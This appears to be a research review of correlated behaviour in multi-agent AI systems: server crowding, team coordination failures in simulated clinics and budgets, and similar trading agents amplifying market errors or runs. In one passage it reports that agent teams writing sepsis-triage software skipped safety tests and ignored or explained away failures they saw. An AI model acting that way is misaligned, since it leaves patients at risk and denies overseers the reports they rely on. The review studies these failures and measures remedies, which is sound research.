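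This works well when each agent has its own identifier. When all four shared one, each agent still took part about a third of the time, but all four made the same choice in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's. Independent agents would do so roughly 20% of the time. The penalty is (1 − 1/3)² = 0.44 if all four take part and (1/3)² = 0.11 if none do. If the four always act together and take part a third of the time, the average penalty is therefore 0.22, compared with 0.056 for independent agents. The measured penalties were 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini.

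Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly, as 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. An honest agent that believed it had followed the instruction could not have known that three others had reached the same answer from the same identifier. Giving each agent a private random number solved the problem in this task. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna took part exactly when their number was below one third.

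In the server task, however, Haiku ignored its number and Luna almost ignored its own. Haiku spread out when explicitly told to send a job to B if the agent's number was below 0.22 and to A otherwise. Haiku and Sol both followed that rule perfectly but completed an average of 7.46 jobs rather than eight, because chance determined how many agents drew a low number. To complete eight every time, someone has to assign the jobs, or the agents need another round to correct the split.

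Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, found a similar limit when a stronger model competed with a weaker one. In their game, agents repeatedly pick one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Suppose each weaker agent picks a predictable side with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent spots this and picks the opposite side with probability q. In a large population, the stronger model's advantage disappears once its share of the agents reaches

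2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 25%. Above it, if the stronger agents keep following the same rule, they cause the crowding themselves and do worse than the weaker ones. In a pilot with 11 agents, a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a small advantage over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two or three had none, and six did worse. Private random numbers made the Pro agents' choices less alike in two of the three larger groups but did not restore the advantage, because the agents rarely followed the numbers. The pilot suggests that a firm gains less from buying the best model when its competitors have bought it too, but it tested only one pair of models and can't establish where the threshold usually lies.

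Crowding is also sometimes harmless. When Ezaki and colleagues left only six jobs to finish, or allowed a second round before the deadline, Haiku's agents all chose A and every job that could be finished was finished. An alarm that sounds whenever copies make the same choice would therefore raise many false alerts. A better alarm would compare the demand on each server with what that server can process in time.

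### One agent for each user

The server agents could not talk to each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether talking helps, using up to five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. It compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages.

In one setting, between four and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens for running jobs on an AI model. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens but the budget is only 100 million. Nadia needs her results for an executive review on Monday, while Rosa's job would use 90 million tokens and can wait until Friday. Each researcher's agent starts with only that researcher's request, but any agent can open a dashboard that lists every job and the remaining budget. An honest agent could therefore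 have reported right away that the jobs didn't fit, but it would have had to ask the other agents to learn whose job mattered most.

Across these scenarios, a coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and a team without messages achieved 7%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 32%, 12% and 2%. The gap was smaller when four developers' agents had to fix and merge code before a release. Coordinators achieved 92% (Opus 5) and 93% (Sonnet 5) in that setting, and messaging teams achieved 81% and 78%. In a setting with group meals and trips, coordinators honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as messaging teams did.

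In the token-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Jobs started automatically, so if no agent intervened, the budget was spent on jobs that never finished. Paliskara and colleagues found that this spending was especially closely associated with the larger teams' lower scores, although teams of different sizes also faced different scenarios.

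Adding a lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others, improved the Claude teams' scores at every size. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users, though the comparison favours the leads somewhat because the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. In the hardest code-merging scenario, however, a lead without guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. When the lead and the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the lead immediately dropped the last item, the score rose to 95%.

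Messages often failed because the agent that needed them hadn't read them. In the setting with group meals and trips, one user might ask for only a side dish, or offer to pay more so that others could pay less. This request reached the inbox of the agent placing the order in 94% to 99% of completed team runs, but was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67%. Questioning the agent just before it paid would not have revealed a request it hadn't read. Paliskara and colleagues added a software check that blocked payment until the agent had read everything, then reran cases that had failed before. The request survived in 73% of the Opus 5 runs and 62% of the Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 46% and 30% when they reran the cases unchanged. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

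### Facts in hand and no appointment

The remaining setting is a clinic with no free appointments. Between 17 and 52 urgent patients phone in during the morning, and a separate agent handles each call. The agent has to give the caller a routine patient's slot and rebook that patient.

In half the scenarios, no single call contains all the facts that make a case urgent. In one, Dennis Ashfold, a fictional 77-year-old patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, phones an agent to ask to postpone next week's blood test. More than an hour later, his daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he started an antibiotic, metronidazole, last night. His chart contains the clinic's advice to test his blood the same day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin. Anyone who put the two calls and the chart together would see that he needs a test today.

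When the facts arrived in pieces like this, messaging teams handled 70% of the urgent cases successfully with Opus 5 and 45% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators, which took every call themselves, handled 85% and 60%. Scattered information explains much of the Sonnet 5 teams' results, since a single agent had all the facts at some point in only 47% of their failures.

Opus 5 failed differently. Its teams missed the deadline for 1,034 of 4,180 urgent patients in these scenarios. In 80% of those cases, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, and in 57% (about 590 patients), the agent dealing with the patient already had them all when it took its last action. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they most often booked the patient for a later day.

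In the server experiment, true, shared information causes the crowding, so even a perfect method for eliciting knowledge would recover only a record that every agent had already read. In the clinic, the method might recover the right facts. A supervisor who asked the agent which patients needed to come in that day might have heard Ashfold's name in time to book him. But the supervisor would have had to know when to ask, and someone would still have had to move an appointment.

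An agent may also have had the facts in its context without drawing the conclusion. Paliskara and colleagues tracked where the facts were, but not what the model inferred from them. Their most successful remedy could have improved either the agents' reasoning or their follow-through. They told every agent to reread the chart against everything it had heard that day, to look for routine appointments it could move, to act on news about a patient from another caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams then did better than their coordinators, which had not received these instructions. The teams were evidently capable of booking most of the patients they had been missing.

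For every model except GPT-5.6 Terra, clinic teams that could not send messages did as well as teams that could, or better. With Opus 5, teams without messaging succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams with it. All the agents could also share facts by reading and writing notes on patients' charts. That may explain why teams managed without messaging, but it doesn't explain why Opus 5 teams did worse with it.

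In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) look more directly at the difference between failing to notice a problem and failing to act on it. They asked a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the data provided made it impossible to meet both targets. A single agent usually favoured catching cases over limiting cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the software than when a single agent did. Two less capable models showed gaps of only about one and five points.

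Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when many could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely than lone agents to test whether the finished system was safe, and even an honest agent had no failure to report if it never ran the test. Agents in teams that did see a failure were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. In those cases, a good question from an overseer could have revealed the failure. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what a safe system must do and to put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code.

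## Trading agents that make the same mistake

When sixteen agents all pick the same server, they get in each other's way whatever their reasons. Traders who all buy the same share can be useful, because if the share is underpriced, their buying moves its price closer to what the company is worth. But if they all misjudge the company in the same direction, their combined orders push the price away from that value.

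The American brokerage Robinhood reported that AI agents were trading in more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues examined how similar such agents' trades are and how that similarity affects prices. They argue that more capable models may make a market riskier because they behave more alike.

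### Splitting a trade in two

Ross and colleagues start with a share that has a true value and a price, which may differ. The gap, G, is the value minus the price. An agent's trade, a, is positive when the agent buys and negative when it sells. They split it into two parts:

a = λG + r

The first part, λG, corrects the price. The number λ measures how strongly the agent usually responds to a gap, and Ross and colleagues estimate it by fitting a straight line to many of the agent's trades. The remainder, r, is the part of the trade that the gap doesn't account for. Suppose a share worth $120 costs $100, and an agent usually buys 1.5 shares for every dollar of gap. The corrective part is a purchase of 30 shares. If the agent buys only 22 because the price has been falling lately, its remainder is −8.

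A remainder may come from an error, a shortage of cash, or a rule of thumb that usually works. Its effect on the price depends on the other agents' remainders. If one agent buys eight shares too few and another buys eight too many, the remainders cancel out, but if every agent buys eight too few, the price stays too low for longer.

### Why more traders may not help

How well the remainders cancel depends on the number of agents, N, the variance of each agent's remainder, σ², and the average correlation between all pairs of remainders, ρ. The variance is the average squared distance of a remainder from its mean, and for simplicity it is the same for every agent. The correlation measures how closely two remainders move together, and is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step.

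The variance of a sum is the sum of all the separate variances and covariances. Here there are N variances of σ² each, and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, counting every pair in both orders. To get the average remainder, one divides the sum by N, which divides the variance by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join. The second doesn't contain N, so the variance can't fall below ρσ², however many agents there are. Ross and colleagues call this limit the floor.

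In the first experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. The average remainder of 100 such agents has a variance of about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if the agents were independent. Adding another 900 agents would lower the variance only from 0.0101 to 0.0100.

Since 0.021 divided by 0.0101 is about 2.1, the 100 agents cancel one another's remainders only about as well as two independent agents would. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) expresses the formula as an effective number of independent agents, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). In its experiment, copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to questions in a simulated market. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48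 as the group grew from five copies to 40, and the market was never more accurate than one copy answering alone.

That support is useful because Ross and colleagues did not vary the number of traders in their own markets. They checked the formula by averaging random draws of two to eight models' answers, and the averages followed it closely. They name larger populations as an important remaining test.

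The floor may also understate the danger in a real market. Ross and colleagues' simulated price responds to the average order, so adding traders doesn't increase the total pressure on it. In a real market, each extra agent brings extra orders while the number of waiting buyers may stay the same, so the total matters more than the average. If the number of agents rises from 100 to 10,000, the typical size of the total remainder grows tenfold when the agents are independent, but about a hundredfold when ρ is 0.48.

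### Are better models more alike?

To measure ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, which differed in the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times. The researchers averaged those answers, subtracted each model's usual response to the gap, and calculated how strongly the remainders correlated between each pair of models.

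Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. Ross and colleagues measured capability without reference to trading, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They ran a regression on a pair's average capability and on whether the two models came from the same provider. It accounted for 58% of the variation in the correlation between paired models' remainders when capability was measured by test scores, and 47.5% when it was measured by ratings. Capability was a significant predictor both times, and sharing a provider was not. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from several providers doesn't address the main source of the similarity.

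The regression's p-values, below 0.001 for the test scores, overstate the strength of the evidence because they are calculated as if the 21 pairs of models were independent. The pairs come from only seven models, and each model is in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data.

The result about providers is weaker still. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider, and a comparison with so few could easily miss a sizeable effect. None of the pairs consists of two copies of one model. Begin and colleagues did compare copies, and found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model and 0.40 between agents running models from different families. Mixing models therefore helps, but not by much. By their formula, ten agents are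 equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones if they run the same model and 2.2 if they run models from different families.

Averaging five answers per scenario removes much of the randomness in a model's choices, so two single trades would correlate less closely than the estimated ρ of 0.48 suggests. The floor would stay the same, because independent randomness increases each agent's variance without changing the covariance between agents.

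A more basic problem is that similar remainders aren't necessarily similar mistakes. The experimenters subtracted only the response to the gap, so the remainder includes sensible responses to things like a price trend or an analyst's view. Stronger models may agree more because they read those details correctly, while weaker ones respond erratically. The floor also depends on σ² as well as ρ. If a better model raised ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 but halved σ² from 0.02 to 0.01, the floor would fall from 0.006 to 0.005. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability could affect both quantities, but they report a single floor for all their models together. The experiment is decent evidence that stronger models behave more alike, but it doesn't establish that they have a higher floor.

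In their two-sided game with 11 agents, Chong, Khor and Ismady also found correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 between the choices of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, and almost none between those of the weaker Flash-Lite agents. Ross and colleagues cite earlier work on shared errors among more than 350 language models.

Nobody has established why better models would be more alike. Ross and colleagues suggest that models trained on overlapping data may learn to detect the same things, or that training on human preferences may push them towards the same responses. Begin and colleagues tested the second idea by comparing models before and after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better-rated of two answers. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version of a model called Tulu 3, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version.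 This could explain why copies of one model agree so often, but the test didn't cover agreement between different companies' models. The questions were also about common misconceptions, on which models may share more errors than usual.

### When the shared information is right

In the second experiment, models traded a single stock over 100 rounds in a simulated market. The stock's true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. Each market contained copies of a single model alongside noise traders, simple programs that buy and sell random amounts. The AI traders saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

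For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders rose. When every trader was an AI agent, the price was off by an average of $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively on gaps between price and value (λ was about 1.51). Sonnet had the highest scores on general capability tests but did worst here because it traded most cautiously (λ was about 1.15), not because its agents shared a mistake.

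The copies' agreement helped in this market because they all saw roughly the same gap between the share's price and its value, and traded to close it. The comparison strongly favored the AI traders, though, because they received an estimate of the share's value, while noise traders know nothing about it. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) also found that language models priced an asset close to its fundamental value, using a classic laboratory market design.

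*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) gives another reason for optimism, but only about herding in which traders watch what others do and copy it. Hansen and Lee repeated well-known experiments on this behaviour with AI agents in place of people, and the agents relied mostly on their own private information instead of following the market. They suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles. Copies of a model can still make the same mistake without watching anyone, because the same inputs lead them to the same conclusion.

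### When the shared information is wrong

In the third experiment, Ross and colleagues added eight market comments to every agent's context in every round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and conflicting. In the false version, all eight claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure.

Suppose the true value has just risen to $120 while the price is still $100. An agent that trusts the $120 estimate buys, but one that believes the estimate is 25% too high values the share at $96 and sells. With neutral comments, every order from all three models moved the price towards the true value. With false comments and only AI traders, 68% of the Gemini agents' orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. The pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Volatility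 increased with the proportion of AI traders, whether the comments were neutral or false.

Agents that believed every false comment could still have an accuracy of around half, so that figure may not show partial resistance. Such agents would sell until the price reached about $96 and then trade in both directions around it. Each purchase below $96 would count as a move towards $120.

The experiment can't show how much of this failure is due to correlation. The comments told the agents what to do, so part of the failure came from agents following instructions. A single agent given the same comments would probably have made the same bad trades. Correlation matters because it stops the bad trades from cancelling out. Isolating that effect would require a market in which equally forceful false comments told some agents that the estimate was too high and others that it was too low. The neutral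 comments don't provide this comparison because they neither called the estimate wrong nor gave instructions.

In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song varied only how many documents trading agents had in common. The agents could not communicate, and all saw the same cryptocurrency market data. The average correlation between their actions was 0.04 when they shared no documents and 0.41 when they shared all of them. Their average profits did not systematically improve as they shared more documents.

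Wang and Saxena showed three models a market snapshot with one false, unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. The report contained no instructions, but DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares they held. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which agents sold as often as the models had and the price responded to total sales. With 100 agents following DeepSeek's pattern, the false headline caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents, it did so in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more, in every run. The simulated share was thinly traded, so crashing a large company's shares would take many more sellers.

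### Would different models make different mistakes?

Ross and colleagues divide the remainder into three parts to show when a mix of models should help. The first comes from training and is common to agents running related models. The second comes from circumstances that all agents share, whichever model they run. The third is specific to each agent. Mixing models makes the first part cancel out better but does not change the second. False commentary that reaches everyone belongs to the second part, so a mix of models would spread the damage less evenly but might not prevent it. Ross and colleagues did not test this, because each of their markets contained only one AI model.

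Some shared circumstances, such as the agents' starting positions, are easier to change than the news. In the simulated markets, Ross and colleagues traced much of this second part to identical starting positions, which led the agents to run out of cash or shares at about the same time and then react in the same way. Giving agents different instructions might also make them trade less alike. Lopez-Lira (2025) found that language models in a simulated stock market consistently followed the strategies they were given, whether as value investors, momentum traders or market makers.

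A mixed population can also act like a uniform one for a while. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built markets with five agents from each of three families of small models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They announced layoffs at a company once with bare facts and once with an explanation. The explanation raised the Mistral agents' rate of trading from 14% of opportunities to 75%, and their share of all orders in that round from 17.5% to 57.4%, although they were only a third of the agents. Across all agents, orders went from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells.

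Li and Bandyopadhyay then tried six other events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to identical facts. This shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% when they repeated the test with different wording. A regulator who counted the models in use would have missed these shifts because the number of models stayed the same.

### Evidence from live prices

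Simulations don't show whether current models agree this much about real companies. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily recommendations by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American shares between February and November 2026. In calm markets, 97.0% of the models' unanimous recommendations to buy or sell a share were to buy. After the market had fallen, 95.6% were still to buy. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority recommendation was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

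A shared habit of optimism is enough to produce the correlation of 0.96, because three models that all say "buy" are all right when the share rises and all wrong when it falls. Their advice still had some value, since unanimous recommendations to buy were right seven to nine percentage points more often than these shares rose in general. The record covers only one person's list of mostly technology companies and a single sell-off, but it shows that asking a second and a third model added almost nothing to the first one's opinion.

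Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave each of 200 agents a portfolio of $100,000 in pretend money to trade at live prices for seven days in October 2026. The agents ran on four models, in groups of ten. Agents in some groups could read each other's posts or notes, while those in other groups worked in isolation. All 50 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five agents in the isolated Opus group bought at the same price in the same second.

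Communication increased the overlap for two of the models. Leaving aside a fund that tracks the whole market, isolated DeepSeek agents had an average of 14% of their money in the same investments, while those that could communicate had 30% to 40%. Because isolated agents already invest somewhat alike, Fayaz and colleagues recommend measuring how much more alike communicating agents are. The similarity hurt returns in this case. The 200 accounts lost about $112,000 on semiconductor shares and gained 0.6% overall in a week when the market fund gained 1.9%. The trades were simulated, so they couldn't move any prices.

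The best evidence of effects on actual prices concerns people who consult a chatbot. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times on the five previous days. Private investors traded 5.6% less during outages, which suggests that many of them were using ChatGPT to decide on trades. Volatility also fell, by 12.1% for the part specific to single companies and by 27.5% for the part common to the whole market. These drops would be expected if ChatGPT had been giving many investors the same ideas, so that their errors added up instead of cancelling out. The study had no data on what anyone asked ChatGPT or which accounts belonged to its users, so the link between ChatGPT's answers and users' trades is an inference.

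Outages have also shown benefits from using AI in trading. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices adjusted to new information more slowly when ChatGPT was down. After ChatGPT's launch, pricing improved more for companies whose shares were more exposed to it, but the improvement peaked after about ten and a half months. The paper explains the peak with a model in which wider use of AI brings more information into prices but also makes traders' errors more alike. This fits Ross and colleagues' two market experiments, in which the same similarity helped with a good estimate and hurt with false comments.

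### What a trader could have reported

An agent in the false-commentary market knew its own order and its reasons. An honest one could have told its investor that it was selling even though the estimate of the share's value pointed the other way, and that it was relying on eight comments from sources it had not checked. The investor might well have stopped the trade. A solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would therefore help more here than with the 50,000 small sales, where every agent's reason for selling could be sound.

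A developer who thought to ask one copy what it would do with such comments could also find this mistake before release, because copies tend to make the same choices.

No agent could have reported ρ, because calculating it requires comparing many agents' trades across many scenarios. An agent might not even have known its own remainder, which depends on how it usually responds to a gap. It also could not have reported the current round's net order flow, the total bought minus the total sold. The price history would have given it only a clue about the flow in earlier rounds, because a falling price in this market meant that traders had sold more than they bought.

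Agents that can see what others hold can point out the risk of holding the same things. In one of Fayaz and colleagues' Opus groups, an agent that could read the others' posts argued that they should not all drop the same hedge, because that would leave them with "one levered semis bet" (a single amplified bet on semiconductors). In a Grok group with shared notes, at least five of the ten agents wrote that they were avoiding stocks their peers held, either because those stocks were crowded or because they did not want to copy. Holdings in that group overlapped by 11%, compared with 8% in the isolated Grok group and 20% to 44% in the Grok groups with message boards. Each arrangement had only one group, so the difference might be due to chance.

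Ross and colleagues could calculate the correlation and the net order flow because they ran every trader. A developer could run the same scenarios on its own models, but without the private instructions and news feeds that customers add. A broker sees its clients' orders and an exchange sees everyone's, but neither necessarily knows which model chose them. Ross and colleagues want audits to measure correlation across models, in addition to the usual tests of individual models. Economists already have suitable measures for live markets, such as the correlation between different agents' positions, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that had applied them to agents trading live.

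## Investors' agents that withdraw or sell together

Traders can also cause losses together without any of them making a mistake. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost far more than they ever had before. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo did not have the funds' own records, so they simulated such strategies on historical prices. They inferred that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash. Other funds held similar shares, so the sale lowered the value of their holdings and triggered their own rules for cutting losses, which led to more selling. No fund knew how far its rivals' holdings overlapped with its own. The strategies rebounded sharply on 10 August.

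On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two American market regulators jointly traced the fall partly to one investor's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, then passed them rapidly back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The program had no measure of how few of the trades came from buyers who meant to keep the contracts. The regulators worked that out from pooled trading records and published their findings almost five months later.

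### When leaving first pays

The best-known case of this kind is a bank run. Depositors who think their bank is sound may still withdraw their money if they expect others to, because the last to withdraw may get nothing. *Ex Machina*, a May 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested AI investors on a similar problem in a mutual fund.

The fund has 50 investors, each with a share worth $1. Thirty of them are AI investors that decide, all at the same time, whether to take their $1 now or wait. The other 20 never withdraw. To pay out $1 in a hurry, the fund has to use up $1.25 of its assets, and those who wait bear that cost. If W investors withdraw and each dollar left in the fund grows to V, an investor who waits receives

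V × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W).

Suppose V is $1.20. If everyone waits, each investor gets $1.20. If 20 investors withdraw, waiting pays $1, the same as withdrawing, and if 29 withdraw, waiting pays 79 cents. An investor that expects more than 20 others to withdraw should withdraw too. If all 30 withdraw, each of them gets $1 and the 20 who never withdraw get 75 cents each. The fund pays out $45 in total instead of $60, although each of the 30 made the best choice given what the others did.

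Whatever the others do, withdrawing is better when V is below $1, and waiting is better when V is above about $1.53. Between those values, two outcomes are stable: all 30 wait, or all 30 withdraw. An honest investor could use the fund's terms to calculate the break-even number of withdrawals, but not how many investors will actually withdraw.

### Learning from losses and reasoning about others

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each Q-learning investor kept a table of estimated payoffs for withdrawing and waiting in each situation. It usually picked the option with the higher estimate but sometimes picked at random, then moved the estimate for that option a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. It repeated this 500,000 times, picking at random less and less often. The second kind was a language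 model, DeepSeek R1, which read a description of the game and decided once. The 30 investors were separate instances of the model, each given the same prompt.

Both kinds behaved as theory predicts when V was very low or very high. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all withdrew if V was below about $1.12 and all waited if it was higher. This rule is best for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by coin toss.

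At V = $1.10, some of the language model's instances waited and others withdrew. Anand and colleagues had a second model sort their written reasoning. Those that waited expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Those that withdrew expected the others to be cautious, treated waiting and withdrawing as equally likely, or planned for the worst. This split also hurts investors. If 15 of them withdraw at this value, those who wait get 98 cents, which is less than they would have got by leaving.

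The disagreement is surprising because nearly all the copies given identical prompts in Ezaki and colleagues' experiments chose the same server, and Anand and colleagues had set their model's randomness to its minimum. They attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between runs, which can change the model's conclusion when several lines of reasoning are equally defensible.

The instances understood the game well. In a version where the fund might fail, Anand and colleagues extracted the break-even number of withdrawals from each instance's reasoning. The average at V = $1.10 was 13.6, against a correct figure of 13.3, and the match was almost exact at higher values of V. A perfect method for eliciting knowledge would therefore have recovered the right break-even number from each instance, along with 30 guesses about what the others would do. It would have recovered even less from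 a Q-learning investor, whose table contains estimated payoffs but no separate record of the other investors, because Q-learning treats their choices as part of the environment.

In the version where the fund could fail, it either doubled the money left in it or lost everything, with the odds set so that the average payoff was the same as before. This barely changed what the language model did. The Q-learning investors, however, learned to withdraw almost always, even when waiting would have paid more on average no matter what the others did.

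Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a bad experience stops someone from trying again. Suppose the fund has an 80% chance of success, so that waiting is worth $1.60 on average if nobody withdraws. Five failures in a row would lower an estimate of $1.60 to 94 cents, less than the certain $1 from withdrawing. The investor would then withdraw, and would seldom wait again to learn that its estimate was too low. Because this bias comes from the learning method, a developer could probably detect it by testing a single investor, but its effect on the fund depends on how many investors share it.

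Giving the language model's instances less certain information made them more predictable. When each saw its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects, they all reasoned that the others would withdraw if their estimates fell below some threshold. In one group, all 30 instances reasoned the same way, but 16 withdrew and 14 waited because their estimates differed. Overall withdrawals closely followed the theory. When the estimates were inaccurate, the Q-learning investors withdrew more often than the theory predicts, though not all of them withdrew.

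An ECB research bulletin of May 2026 calls the language model "less prone" to runs, but compares it with Q-learning, not with people. Hansen and Lee found that AI agents herd less than people in the sense of copying other traders, but an investor can join a run without copying anyone, simply because leaving late is expensive. Anand and colleagues also tested only one language model, on a single decision that all agents made at the same time. Real depositors' agents could watch withdrawals build up and reconsider every few seconds.

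### Rules that sell on the same day

Agents that follow the same rule can also sell together, even if none of them considers what the others might do. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026), an independent researcher, simulated a future in which AI agents manage savings for large numbers of clients. The study uses a simulation, calibrated to market data and surveys, because data on how such agents trade do not yet exist at scale. The simulated agents are programs with fixed rules, not language models.

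Each agent forms a view of 20 large American shares, moves some of its client's money towards those it prefers, checks the risk and trades. In the standard version, the agents hold 5% of the market. Half of them have a volatility target, so they hold fewer shares when prices swing more widely. Three in ten have a drawdown control, which sells half of the client's shares once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.

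Kohli first calculated how many independent opinions the agents represent. Two clients' agents may hold similar views because they use the same provider's model, or because different providers' models agree. Let H be the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli takes the correlation between different providers' models to be 0.48, from Ross and colleagues' trading experiment, so the average correlation between the models behind two clients is 0.48 + 0.52H. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide, which makes H about 0.66. Kohli also assumes that the model accounts for 60% of the variation in agents' views and the client's circumstances for the rest. With a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is then

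1 / [0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66)] ≈ 2.0.

More clients would not raise this number. Dividing the clients among very many equally popular providers would raise it only to 3.5.

In the simulation, selling across the whole market did not increase when fewer providers dominated, even though the agents had so few independent opinions. An agent that favors one share usually buys it with money from selling another, so shared opinions crowd the agents into particular shares without taking much money out of the market.

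The risk rules do take money out of the market. Kohli set each client's volatility target in proportion to the share of savings that the client normally keeps in the market. If the market's volatility doubles from 20% to 40%, each portfolio's volatility rises to about twice its target, whether the client is cautious or bold, and each agent sells roughly half of its client's shares. The rule is sensible protection for each client, but it gives every agent that uses it a reason to sell on the same day.

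Kohli's main measure is the five-day fall in the whole market caused by the agents that is exceeded in only 1% of periods. It was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5% and 2.16% when they held 15%. Kohli compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that has the same opinions but reviews each client once a month, on days that vary by client. The agents' figure was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the older adviser's. The exact ratio is uncertain. At a 5% market share, it was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

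The agents did the most damage in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the share prices of 2020 with agents holding 10% of the market, they deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of the slower 2008 crash, they sold early and began buying back before the low point, which was 1.5 percentage points higher than without them. Ordinary volatility hardly changed: in one ten-year run, it was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have had no warning.

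Selling can also feed on itself, as it did in 2007. If each 1% fall triggers enough selling to lower prices by a further κ%, and that fall triggers more selling in turn, the original fall grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − κ).

With κ at 0.5, the fall doubles. Kohli's estimates were much smaller. Even in a deliberately harsh version, where every agent had a risk rule and the agents held up to 20% of the market, κ reached only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6% larger. This suggests that the simulated agents mostly reacted at the same time to the same outside shock and only slightly to each other's selling, which is closer to a simultaneous sale than a run.

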